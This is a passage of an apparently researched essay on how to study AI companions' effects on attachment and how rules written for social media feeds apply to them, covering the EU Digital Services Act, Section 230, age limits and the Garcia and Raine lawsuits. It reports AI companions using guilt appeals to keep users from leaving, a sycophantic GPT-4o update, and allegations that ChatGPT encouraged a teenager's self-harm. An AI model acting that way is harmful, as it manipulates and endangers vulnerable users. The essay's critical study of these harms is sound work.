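| Data donation | Real use by real people | Privacy protection for everyone the user mentions | Donors don't represent all users |
| Browser extensions | Blocking a service or adding reminders | To alter replies, researchers usually need their own agent | Most extensions can't reach phone apps |
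| Deactivation studies | Measuring the effect of the whole product | Longer follow-up and support for attached users | The most attached people may refuse |
| Company experiments | Random assignment of real users | Outcomes beyond ratings and repeat use | Outsiders can't check unpublished results |
| Data access under EU law | A legal route to internal records | Requests for test results as well as content | Companion apps are mostly too small |

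### Test accounts and simulated users

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. Reporters programmed one to linger on sad videos, and eventually 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. The account only had to watch some videos and skip others.

To test an agent, an account has to write messages to it. De Freitas and colleagues had a language model write them when they audited how companion apps reply to goodbyes. Testers also need many conversations, because an agent can answer the same message differently each time. If an agent encouraged self-harm in 1% of crisis conversations, a tester would need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95).

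Tests of relational agents also need to cover long conversations. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the user and looked for 14 human-like behaviours in the replies. Most of these behaviours first appeared after several turns, so a test of single replies would have missed them. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to an agent, and the measured behaviours helped predict how human-like people found it.

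That is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the agent's behaviour. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep or cancel dinner with a friend. If it writes that it has become attached, it may only be repeating a familiar story about people who fall in love with machines. It is also likely to be more patient and articulate than many real users, since developers train language models to be helpful.

Researchers could check simulated users against trials that real people have completed. For example, they could run simulated users through the same four weeks as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues and see whether liking falls while separation distress rises. The simulator must not have learned the trial's results during training, or it could reproduce them. A simulator that passed could help researchers choose which versions of an agent to test on people, but relying on it for a new kind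 of agent or a much longer relationship would still be risky.

### Donated conversations

EU data protection law lets people request a copy of their data, which they can then donate to researchers. Data donation works better for agents than for feeds in that the data can be more complete. A chat export can include everything both sides wrote, while a TikTok history mostly lists the videos someone watched, and researchers have to find the videos themselves.

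Getting enough suitable conversations is difficult. *From Reliance to Overreliance* uses chats from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats, but 37 sent only screenshots. The researchers also removed transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 people. Removing them makes sense because a character's despair may not be the user's own, but it also excludes a common way of using these apps.

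Even the remaining chats are of little use for studying long relationships. Before the researchers removed role-play, 63 donors had usable timestamps, and half of their histories spanned about two and a half hours or less. People may also hold back their most embarrassing chats, or be more willing to donate if an agent has harmed them. If the man donates his chats, he also shares his sister's side of the quarrel without her consent. The researchers handled the privacy risk partly by running open models on their own computers, so no conversation went to another AI company.

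A company can study far more people by using software to analyse its logs. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to summarize conversations without personal details, then groups similar summaries and hides groups below a minimum size. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT used automated labels to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. They also surveyed over 4,000 users, which matters because logs don't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends. The public still has to trust the company's choice of which labels to use and which results to publish.

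### Altering a conversation

A browser extension can reorder posts because they already exist when the page loads. Chan and colleagues used screenshots because outsiders can't change a post's rank on Reddit's live popular feed. They rotated the order of each set of ten posts. This gave ten versions to test instead of the 3.6 million possible orders and mostly kept each post beside the same neighbours.

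Neither approach transfers well to a chat, in which each reply depends on the previous ones. Suppose an extension deletes the sentence "I've been worrying about you all day" from the agent's reply. The user never sees it, but it stays in the text the model receives for its next reply. The agent may then refer to a worry the user knows nothing about.

Researchers can avoid this problem by running their own agent. This is much easier than building a realistic copy of TikTok, which would need millions of posts and the people who make them. With an open model, researchers can write the persona, control the notes and change one trait at a time.

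The steering vector in the Kirk trial also let researchers adjust the strength of a trait. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak. One disadvantage of using a special agent is that it is new to participants, while many real users have had their companion for years.

### Taking the agent away

Zhao and colleagues have shown that a deactivation study can work for general-purpose AI. Companions are harder to study this way because a person who feels worse after three days without one may have lost something that helped them, or may be going through withdrawal from a companion that wasn't helping. Researchers would have to follow people long enough to tell the difference, and nobody knows how long that is.

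Someone who gives up Replika for a study could describe the same character to ChatGPT and continue the relationship there. Blocking every chatbot would prevent this, but it would also take away help with work and homework, so any change in mood might have nothing to do with companionship.

A gentler option is to recruit people who already want to use their AI companion less. Researchers could help a randomly chosen half cut down right away and offer the rest the same help two months later. The results would apply to people for whom the question is urgent, but not to contented users.

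### Why spillover is less of a problem

Experiments on agents have a clear advantage over feed experiments because giving one participant a warmer agent hardly changes other participants' conversations. In a feed experiment, the treatment can also affect the control group. If half of a group of friends receive a calmer feed and share fewer angry posts as a result, their friends in the control group also see fewer angry posts, and the trial underestimates the effect.

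Researchers can reduce this spillover by assigning everyone in a university or town to the same feed. But people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. If each town supplies 50 participants and 5% of the variation in an outcome is between towns, the trial needs 1 + (49 × 0.05) = 3.45 times as many people as one that assigns individuals.

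Agent trials can usually assign individuals to conditions, though some spillover can occur if participants share an agent in a group chat or a developer retrains it on their ratings. Even when spillover is low, an agent may affect people outside the trial. To learn how it affects the man's sister, researchers would have to survey her too, even though only he talks to the agent. They would also need other methods to study what happens when most of a society uses such agents.

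### Company experiments

Companies can test changes on far more people than academics can recruit. But the flattering GPT-4o update shows that a large test can mislead when users like the worse version. The tests would be better if companies also asked a sample of users, some weeks later, about their loneliness, their friendships and how hard it would be to stop using the agent.

A randomized test can also hurt people. If a company randomly switches some existing users to a colder character, it may cause the kind of grief that Replika users described in 2023. Assigning versions only to new users avoids this, but the company then has to wait for relationships to develop.

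Outsiders can't count on companies to share results. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024.

### Which chatbots Article 40 reaches

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from very large platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Article 40(12) covers the service's public data. Researchers vetted by national regulators can also request internal data under Article 40(4).

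ChatGPT is so far the only chatbot that the European Commission has designated in its own right under the Digital Services Act. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the decision on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. As of early December, researchers can't yet use the Act to demand ChatGPT data.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, though it called the product a "hybrid service". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI didn't contest this description. It is unclear whether researchers will get data about conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging.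 They argue that ChatGPT's chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT selects news sources but not its conversations with lonely people seeking comfort.

Character.AI and Replika are not on the Commission's list of designated services, which was last updated in August, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers may find it easier to get data about an agent inside a designated service, if the agent counts as one of the related systems whose risks the service must assess. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request for data about the AI-written summaries in Google's search engine, which is a designated service. Researchers could try similar requests about My AI on Snapchat or Meta AI on Instagram. They might therefore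 get data about a minor feature of a huge platform, but not about an app devoted to companionship.

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act can give researchers access to large numbers of public posts from feeds. It helps much less with chats, because almost nothing people tell an agent is public. Research on relationships will therefore depend mostly on Article 40(4), which has been slow to produce results. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mainly for social media data. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller described in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

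Requesting platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act can take up to 175 working days, or nearly nine months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. A team that requested TikTok data on the first possible day, in October 2025, learned in February that its request had failed to meet five of seven conditions. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) lists insufficient proof of data security among the reasons. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), applicants must also belong to a research institution, study either the risks to society that the Act covers or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge.

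Bruns notes that researchers have asked for records of the experiments that platforms run on their own features. For relational agents, such records could be more useful than transcripts because they would show what happened when a company randomly changed a character's memory or manner. The company could also release averages without exposing anyone's secrets.

### Measuring reliance that builds over weeks

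Researchers also have to decide what to look for in a conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the November 2026 study of donated chats, lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI make emotional judgements. It lists 35 harms separately, including distress and isolation. Keeping the two lists separate is useful because a person can rely on an agent without being harmed.

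At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which people also do with friends, so the 63.2% figure doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of users were overreliant. The behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages that showed them.

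The researchers then tested whether three open language models could detect the behaviours. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct (precision) with the share of real cases it finds (recall). For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of the detector scored at least 0.70 out of 1. The detectors never found the other two, which were compulsively returning to the AI and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. These appeared only once and five times in the chats, but they are among the most direct signs of dependence and displacement.

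The scores would also be lower in ordinary use. Users deferred to the AI on emotional matters in one in five test messages, but in only 87 of the 12,726 messages in the full set of chats. The best detector for this behaviour had an F1 of 0.93. If its precision and recall were both 0.93, it would find 93 of every 100 real cases in the test and wrongly flag seven of every 400 other messages, a false-alarm rate of 1.75%. Applied to all the chats, it would find about 81 real cases and raise about 221 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

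That estimate may be too pessimistic, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult. But the researchers also picked the best of many versions using the same chats, which tends to inflate the result. They warn that the scores don't show the detector's precision at natural rates. A detector like this could help people choose which conversations to read, but it would be a poor basis for automatically warning users or restricting accounts.

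Labeling each message in isolation, even perfectly, wouldn't show whether a problem was growing. It may mean little if a user writes once that only his AI companion understands him, but it is more worrying if he writes it 30 times in a month and stops mentioning his friends. Researchers therefore need dated conversations from the same person, along with surveys about their life outside the app.

Researchers need a separate measure of the agent's behaviour. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three samples to read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbot. Their final scale has eight items covering uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement. It is useful for questions with no correct answer to check against, such as the man's quarrel. Language models could also use the scale to distinguish flattering chatbots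 from challenging ones.

But the raters were onlookers who each read a single conversation, and someone in distress may experience the same reply differently. Chatbots that raters found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. Researchers studying warmth should therefore report the agreement items separately, or they could mistake an enthusiastic manner for flattery.

### A trial that separates the three features

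No trial has yet varied reciprocity, memory and emotional expression independently in the same agent. Researchers could do this with a factorial design, which randomly turns each feature on or off. For the man who has quarrelled with his sister, the features might look like this:

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "Here are some ways to restart a conversation after a quarrel." | "She called you selfish. Did that word hurt?" |
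| Memory | The agent receives only today's conversation | The agent also receives notes from earlier days |
| Emotional expression | The agent claims no feelings | "I've been worrying about you." |

Three features with two settings each give eight versions. Every participant helps to test all three features, because half of them have memory, half have reciprocity and half have an agent that claims feelings. The total needed to detect the average effect of one feature is:

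participants = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. For *d* = 0.2, the trial needs 4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784 people, or 98 for each version.

Critics of companions often worry about features in combination, which are harder to test. Suppose memory raises attachment by 0.3 standard deviations when the agent claims feelings, but only by 0.1 when it doesn't. The difference of 0.2 is an interaction. Each effect is estimated from half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs 3,136 people, four times as many as a trial of a single effect of 0.2. Testing whether the interaction changes by 0.2 when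 reciprocity is on would take 12,544 people.

If a fifth of participants dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 3,920 people for 3,136 to finish. They could recruit fewer by also measuring each outcome at the start. If the first and last scores had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut the number who must finish to about 1,600.

Varying each feature separately may be harder than recruiting enough people. An agent that remembers the quarrel but never responds to what the man says has few ways to show that it remembers. It could use its notes for practical matters, such as reminding him of an appointment. Raters who don't know which version they are reading should check that each feature changes without the others. They should also check that all versions agree with users equally often, because steering an agent to be warmer made it more sycophantic in the Kirk trial.

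A ninth group without an agent would show whether any version was better or worse than none. Participants should also choose how often to use the agent for at least part of the trial, since a fixed schedule can't reveal compulsive use.

### The ethics of creating and ending attachment

Such a trial would deliberately make some people attached to a program and then take it away. Informed consent is essential. When the results of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment appeared in 2014, critics objected that users had never knowingly agreed to take part. But consent to this kind of trial can't be fully informed, because people can't know in advance how attached they will become.

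Researchers could tell participants that the agent may express feelings it doesn't have and that access will end on a fixed date, concealing only which version each person receives. An independent board could stop the trial if people became seriously distressed. The ending needs as much planning as the rest of the trial. It should include reminders, a chance to say goodbye, support from a person and a follow-up some months later. Letting people keep the agent would spare them the loss but could prolong dependence the trial created.

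Excluding people at high risk makes a trial safer but less informative about those most likely to be harmed. Researchers can partly solve this problem by testing protections instead of risks. Assigning a lonely 14-year-old to a clingy companion would be hard to justify, but with suitable consent, researchers could randomly remove guilt appeals for some teenagers who already use a product that has them.

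Researchers can also learn from changes they didn't cause, as Braghieri and colleagues did with Facebook's spread across US colleges. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, some 17-year-olds lost a companion that 18-year-olds could keep. Comparing users just below and just above the age limit could show how losing a companion affected the younger group. But some teenagers lie about their age, and researchers may most need to study those who are attached enough to a character to lie to keep it.

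## Which rules written for feeds work on relational agents?

Most rules for online platforms date from when feeds were the main worry. Each assumes something about how a product harms people, for example that someone has posted a harmful item and the company can delete it. Whether a rule works on a relational agent depends mostly on whether its assumption still holds.

Opinions differ on how many rules written for feeds work on relational agents. *Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) finds that takedown procedures and age restrictions can apply to AI companions, as far as enforcement technology allows. Wu also expects antitrust measures and lawsuits to help against addictive designs, but is unsure about legislation. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is more sceptical. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation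 (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, Ambrose argues that many US bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans that already failed on social media.

| Tool | What it assumes | Does this hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and takedown | Someone posted a lasting item that others can see and report | Only for public characters and shared images |
| Immunity for user content | The harmful words came from a user | Mostly not, since the company's model writes them |
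| Minimum ages and age checks | Children are at greater risk, and a law can name the risky products | Partly |
| Limits on infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications | The product keeps going until the user stops it | Yes for notifications, hardly at all for the others |
| Time limits and break reminders | Harm grows with time, and a pause lets people reconsider | Partly, since short daily chats can build attachment |
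| A non-personalized feed | Users can switch off the ranking that harms them | No |
| Risk assessment | A company can find a risk before it does much harm | Yes, if the tests last long enough |
| Product liability | A safer design would have prevented the injury | Yes, but causation is hard to prove |

### Taking down a message nobody else has seen

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone can report illegal content to the service that hosts it. The service must then decide what to do, and it may become liable if it knowingly leaves illegal content up. This works for feeds. If a student posts an unlawful video of a classmate, the classmate can find and report it, and removing it prevents more people from seeing it there.

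Suppose a companion app tells a man that his sister has never cared about him. The message probably isn't illegal, and she can't report it because she never sees it. Even if the company deleted it an hour later, he would already have read it, and the model could write something similar the next evening. User reports can still help developers find faults in a model, but this is more like reporting a faulty appliance than getting a post taken down.

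Takedown works better when users publish characters for others to talk to. In 2024, Drew Crecente found that someone had made a Character.AI character with the name and photograph of his murdered daughter. The company removed it after the family complained. Wu's view that takedown applies to companions seems right for cases like this one, but they are a small part of what happens on these apps. A moderator could read a year of the man's chats and find no message to remove. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) points out that content rules look for harm in particular outputs and so miss harm that comes from the relationship.

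### Immunity for other people's words

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the author but not Facebook. The law counts anyone who helped create even part of the content as a provider.

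A companion's reply comes from the company's own model, so it is hard to argue that somebody else supplied it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said it should not protect generative AI output. A company could answer that its model learned from other people's writing, or that a user wrote the character's instructions and steered the conversation. Such arguments seem stronger for an AI summary that closely follows a web page than for a character that tells a user it loves him. Wu thinks binding decisions or enforcement actions will have to settle the matter.

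If Section 230 doesn't apply, people harmed by an agent will find it easier to sue than people harmed by a post. Some scholars would welcome that. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, researchers who study platforms treat Section 230 as a warning against failing to build accountability into the law early.

### Minimum ages and age checks

An age limit applies to the user rather than to a post or a ranking, so it could work on agents, but it is hard to decide which agents to include. In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media and under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that the chatbot ban treats romance as the danger, when teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. Extending the ban to ChatGPT would also stop them from using it for help with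 homework.

Age limits also miss adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death cases against OpenAI over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Five lawsuits can't show how harm is distributed by age, but a minimum age of 18 would not have protected three of these people.

Ambrose mainly objects that checking everyone's age makes companies collect more personal information, including from adults, and that a ban cuts children off from the benefits of chatbots. Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and require apps with age-restricted content to check for this flag. California's new companion law also relies on age signals from operating systems, so the two sides are closer here than their rhetoric suggests. But Ambrose's flag is optional, so it wouldn't protect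 a child whose parents never set it.

In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), the law professor Gaia Bernstein defends bans by comparing them to product recalls, which take an unsafe product off the market until the manufacturer fixes it. On this view, a ban can end once the company proves that its product is safe for children. This answers the complaint that bans ignore the benefits of agents, because a safer agent could still provide them. However, a company recalling a car usually knows which part to replace. Unless lawmakers specify what a companion must do before it can return to the market, such as letting users leave without begging them to stay, a recall could easily become a permanent ban.

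### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, partly because infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion, based on ByteDance's reported 2025 revenue target of $186 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

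The Commission's reasoning closely matches the potato-chip model of feeds, in which each appealing post keeps the user from stopping to think. Ending infinite scroll or autoplay gives the user that chance again. In July 2026 members of the European Parliament went further, demanding a "youth mode" without addictive features. Agence France-Presse's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists the EU's concerns as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender systems.

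Only notifications have a close equivalent in a chat. A companion can message someone who has put the phone away, and a message from a character they miss may be harder to ignore than a notification about a like, though nobody seems to have compared the two. Infinite scroll and autoplay don't carry over, because most replies arrive only after the user has written something. The agent can still encourage another message by, for example, ending every turn with a question or hinting at "one more thing" when the user says goodbye. A law that names infinite scroll won't cover these tactics, but one that bans obstructing a user's attempt to leave could apply to both feeds and companions.

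### Time limits and break reminders

Time limits became much more important in August 2026, when Meta settled claims by nearly every US state. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta settles for $18 billion in claims over alleged child social media* reports that Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and to block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent consents. These terms last ten years.

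The same limits on a companion app would probably protect sleep and might leave more time for friends, but they would do much less to reduce attachment. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to an agent for five to ten minutes each weekday, and their separation distress rose. A two-hour limit wouldn't have interrupted any of those sessions. Days off may not help much either. In the toy model of attachment, a daily user's attachment approaches 10, and skipping one day a week lowers the peak only to about 9.

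A forced break also creates a goodbye, and several companion apps have used guilt or curiosity at that point to keep people talking. A rule that cuts off the chat should therefore cover what the agent writes just before the break. It would also need an exception for emergencies, so that someone thinking of suicide at 2 a.m. gets a route to human help and not just a closed app. ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) reports that experts think the protections in the Meta settlement can't easily be applied to AI because young people use it differently.

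Reminders are even weaker because they assume that people who learn how long they have been chatting will choose to stop. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* doubts this when a product adapts to their emotions. Ambrose also opposes warning labels and legally imposed time limits, but wants companies to give parents tools to set limits. The *Digital Addiction* trial found that some people welcome such tools for feeds. Companion apps could offer the same option at little cost, and researchers could test whether it reduces dependence or only time spent chatting.

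### Switching off personalization

The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling the user. California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further by banning addictive features for under-16s, including autoplay and feeds built around a user's history and profile. Meta objects that it also uses personalization to give teenagers age-appropriate posts, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). This is a fair point about some posts, but a company can filter out violent or sexual material using only a user's age, not their viewing history.

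Rules for switching off a feed's ranking don't apply directly to relational agents, which have no ranking. The nearest equivalent is switching off an agent's memory, but memory had little effect on attachment in the Kirk trial. A legislator could instead require agents to have a "neutral" manner, but would have to define "neutral", whereas anyone can check whether a feed shows the newest posts first.

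### Free speech

US companies have challenged limits on feeds as violations of the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and orders posts according to its standards. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which roughly describes an engagement-optimized feed.

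NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, also sued over a 2024 California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Companies could use similar arguments against AB 1709, and the decision suggests the limits on feeds have a reasonable chance of surviving.

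Rules for agents could face stricter review than rules for feeds, because US courts are usually tougher on laws that depend on content. A ban on telling users "I missed you" targets particular words, whereas a ban on profile-based ranking applies whatever the posts are about. So the more precisely a law targets relational harm, the more it may look like censorship. States could answer that consumer law already forbids companies from deceiving customers, and that a program's claim to miss someone is a false statement about a product. That argument is more convincing when a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist than when a user has asked for a romantic story.

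### "Addictive design" becomes a legal term

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, but neither is law yet. Both proposals use the term "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, the parts that create legal duties.

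The Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law and add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The KIDS Act adds to existing duties. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 28 of the DSA already requires all but the smallest platforms to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines on that duty run to more than 60 pages and include advice on recommender systems.

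ITIF (2026) calls "addictive design" a made-up category. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, says that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction. He adds that if leading to "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, the label might fit books and television.

A consumer law doesn't need a medical diagnosis of addiction, although Grady is right that the word "addictive" suggests one that doctors can't make. The law could rest on evidence that people use a product more than they want to. The *Digital Addiction* trial provides some, because it measured weak self-control and not merely enjoyment. The trial also suggests how a court might distinguish a feed from a long novel, since few people pay for tools to limit how much they read.

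Grady's worry about "excessive" use applies more strongly to agents, for a reason he doesn't mention. A definition based on the amount of use can miss harm that occurs with little use. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic agent became slightly less satisfied with their friends, although they talked to it only every other day. An off switch is similarly limited because it only works on a feature that can be separated from the rest, such as autoplay. A user can turn off a companion's notifications, but can't turn off its tendency to agree without changing the rest of the conversation.

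The details of the proposed Digital Fairness Act could still change. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a regulation supported by delegated acts, which let the Commission fill in some details without a new law. If those powers covered addictive features, the Commission could extend the rules to tactics that only agents use. Sibony and colleagues list AI agents among the subjects that still need careful study.

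### Risk assessment

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess each year whether their services create certain serious risks, including to minors and to people's mental well-being, and to act to reduce those risks. This duty doesn't depend on posts, rankings or scrolling, so it carries over to relational agents better than most rules written for feeds. A company can assess whether its agent makes people dependent, just as it can assess whether its feed makes them lose sleep.

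The DSA assessment depends on what the company measures. OpenAI's checks before the flattering GPT-4o update looked good because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A company that counts only forbidden messages will similarly miss users' attachment to the agent. A useful assessment would follow users for months and include people who have tried to quit. Most companion apps are also too small for the DSA to require this assessment.

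### The social media addiction trials

While legislators argued about features, people sued the companies over addiction. By June 2026 there were more than 3,300 such suits against Meta, Google, Snap and ByteDance in California state court, and about 2,400 in a federal court there, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026).

An early ruling by a California state court in 2023 shaped the state cases. The court held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence. To win on negligence, plaintiffs must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict product liability can apply to a defective product even if the company was careful. The court found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim.

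The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. To avoid Section 230, her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought over children's safety.

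In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 didn't cover the companies' design choices, and the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. Meta appealed in July, maintaining that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". A week later, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had appealed too. A higher court could still reject the distinction between design and content that the verdict depends on.

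Later cases mostly ended in settlements. In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports that the deal also disables features such as like counts. The deal excludes New Mexico, which had already won its case, and Florida, whose attorney general considered the terms too weak. Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported on 30 October. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with two teenagers days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

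### Garcia and Raine

Two cases brought by bereaved parents have tested similar claims against AI agents.

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Sewell Setzer III, 14, used Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024 | Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT and died by suicide in April 2025 |
| Alleged | Defects in the app contributed to his death | ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm |
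| Decided | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025 | No court had ruled on duty, defect or causation by early 2026 |
| Outcome | Settled before a trial | Part of a coordinated group of cases |

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, stresses that the judge also kept Google and the founders in the case.

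Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's conclusion that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both are defensible. The judge treated the app as a product for some claims, but she was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

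Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to the summary of their complaint in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also say that it failed to end dangerous conversations, and that designing it for engagement conflicted with its safety rules. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

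In February 2026 a California court coordinated Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expects to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had no history of mental health problems, according to his family's lawyers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

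### Why design claims have travelled better

To apply a content rule, someone has to identify the harmful message, and immunity depends on who wrote it. A design claim is about what the company built. Plaintiffs against Meta had to separate the scrolling from the posts, which other people had made, but those suing OpenAI don't face that problem because the company built the system that wrote every reply. A design claim also fits harm that accumulates, because it can cover months of conversation, as well as features such as memory and a failure to stop.

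Courts in California often ask whether a safer design was practical. Plaintiffs could cite Flourish, a companion app that let users leave without manipulating them in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Companies' own changes may also help plaintiffs. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced teen accounts that ban romantic chats and any suggestion that ChatGPT has personal feelings toward the user. Rules of evidence often stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove fault, but plaintiffs may still be able to use them to show that a different design is possible.

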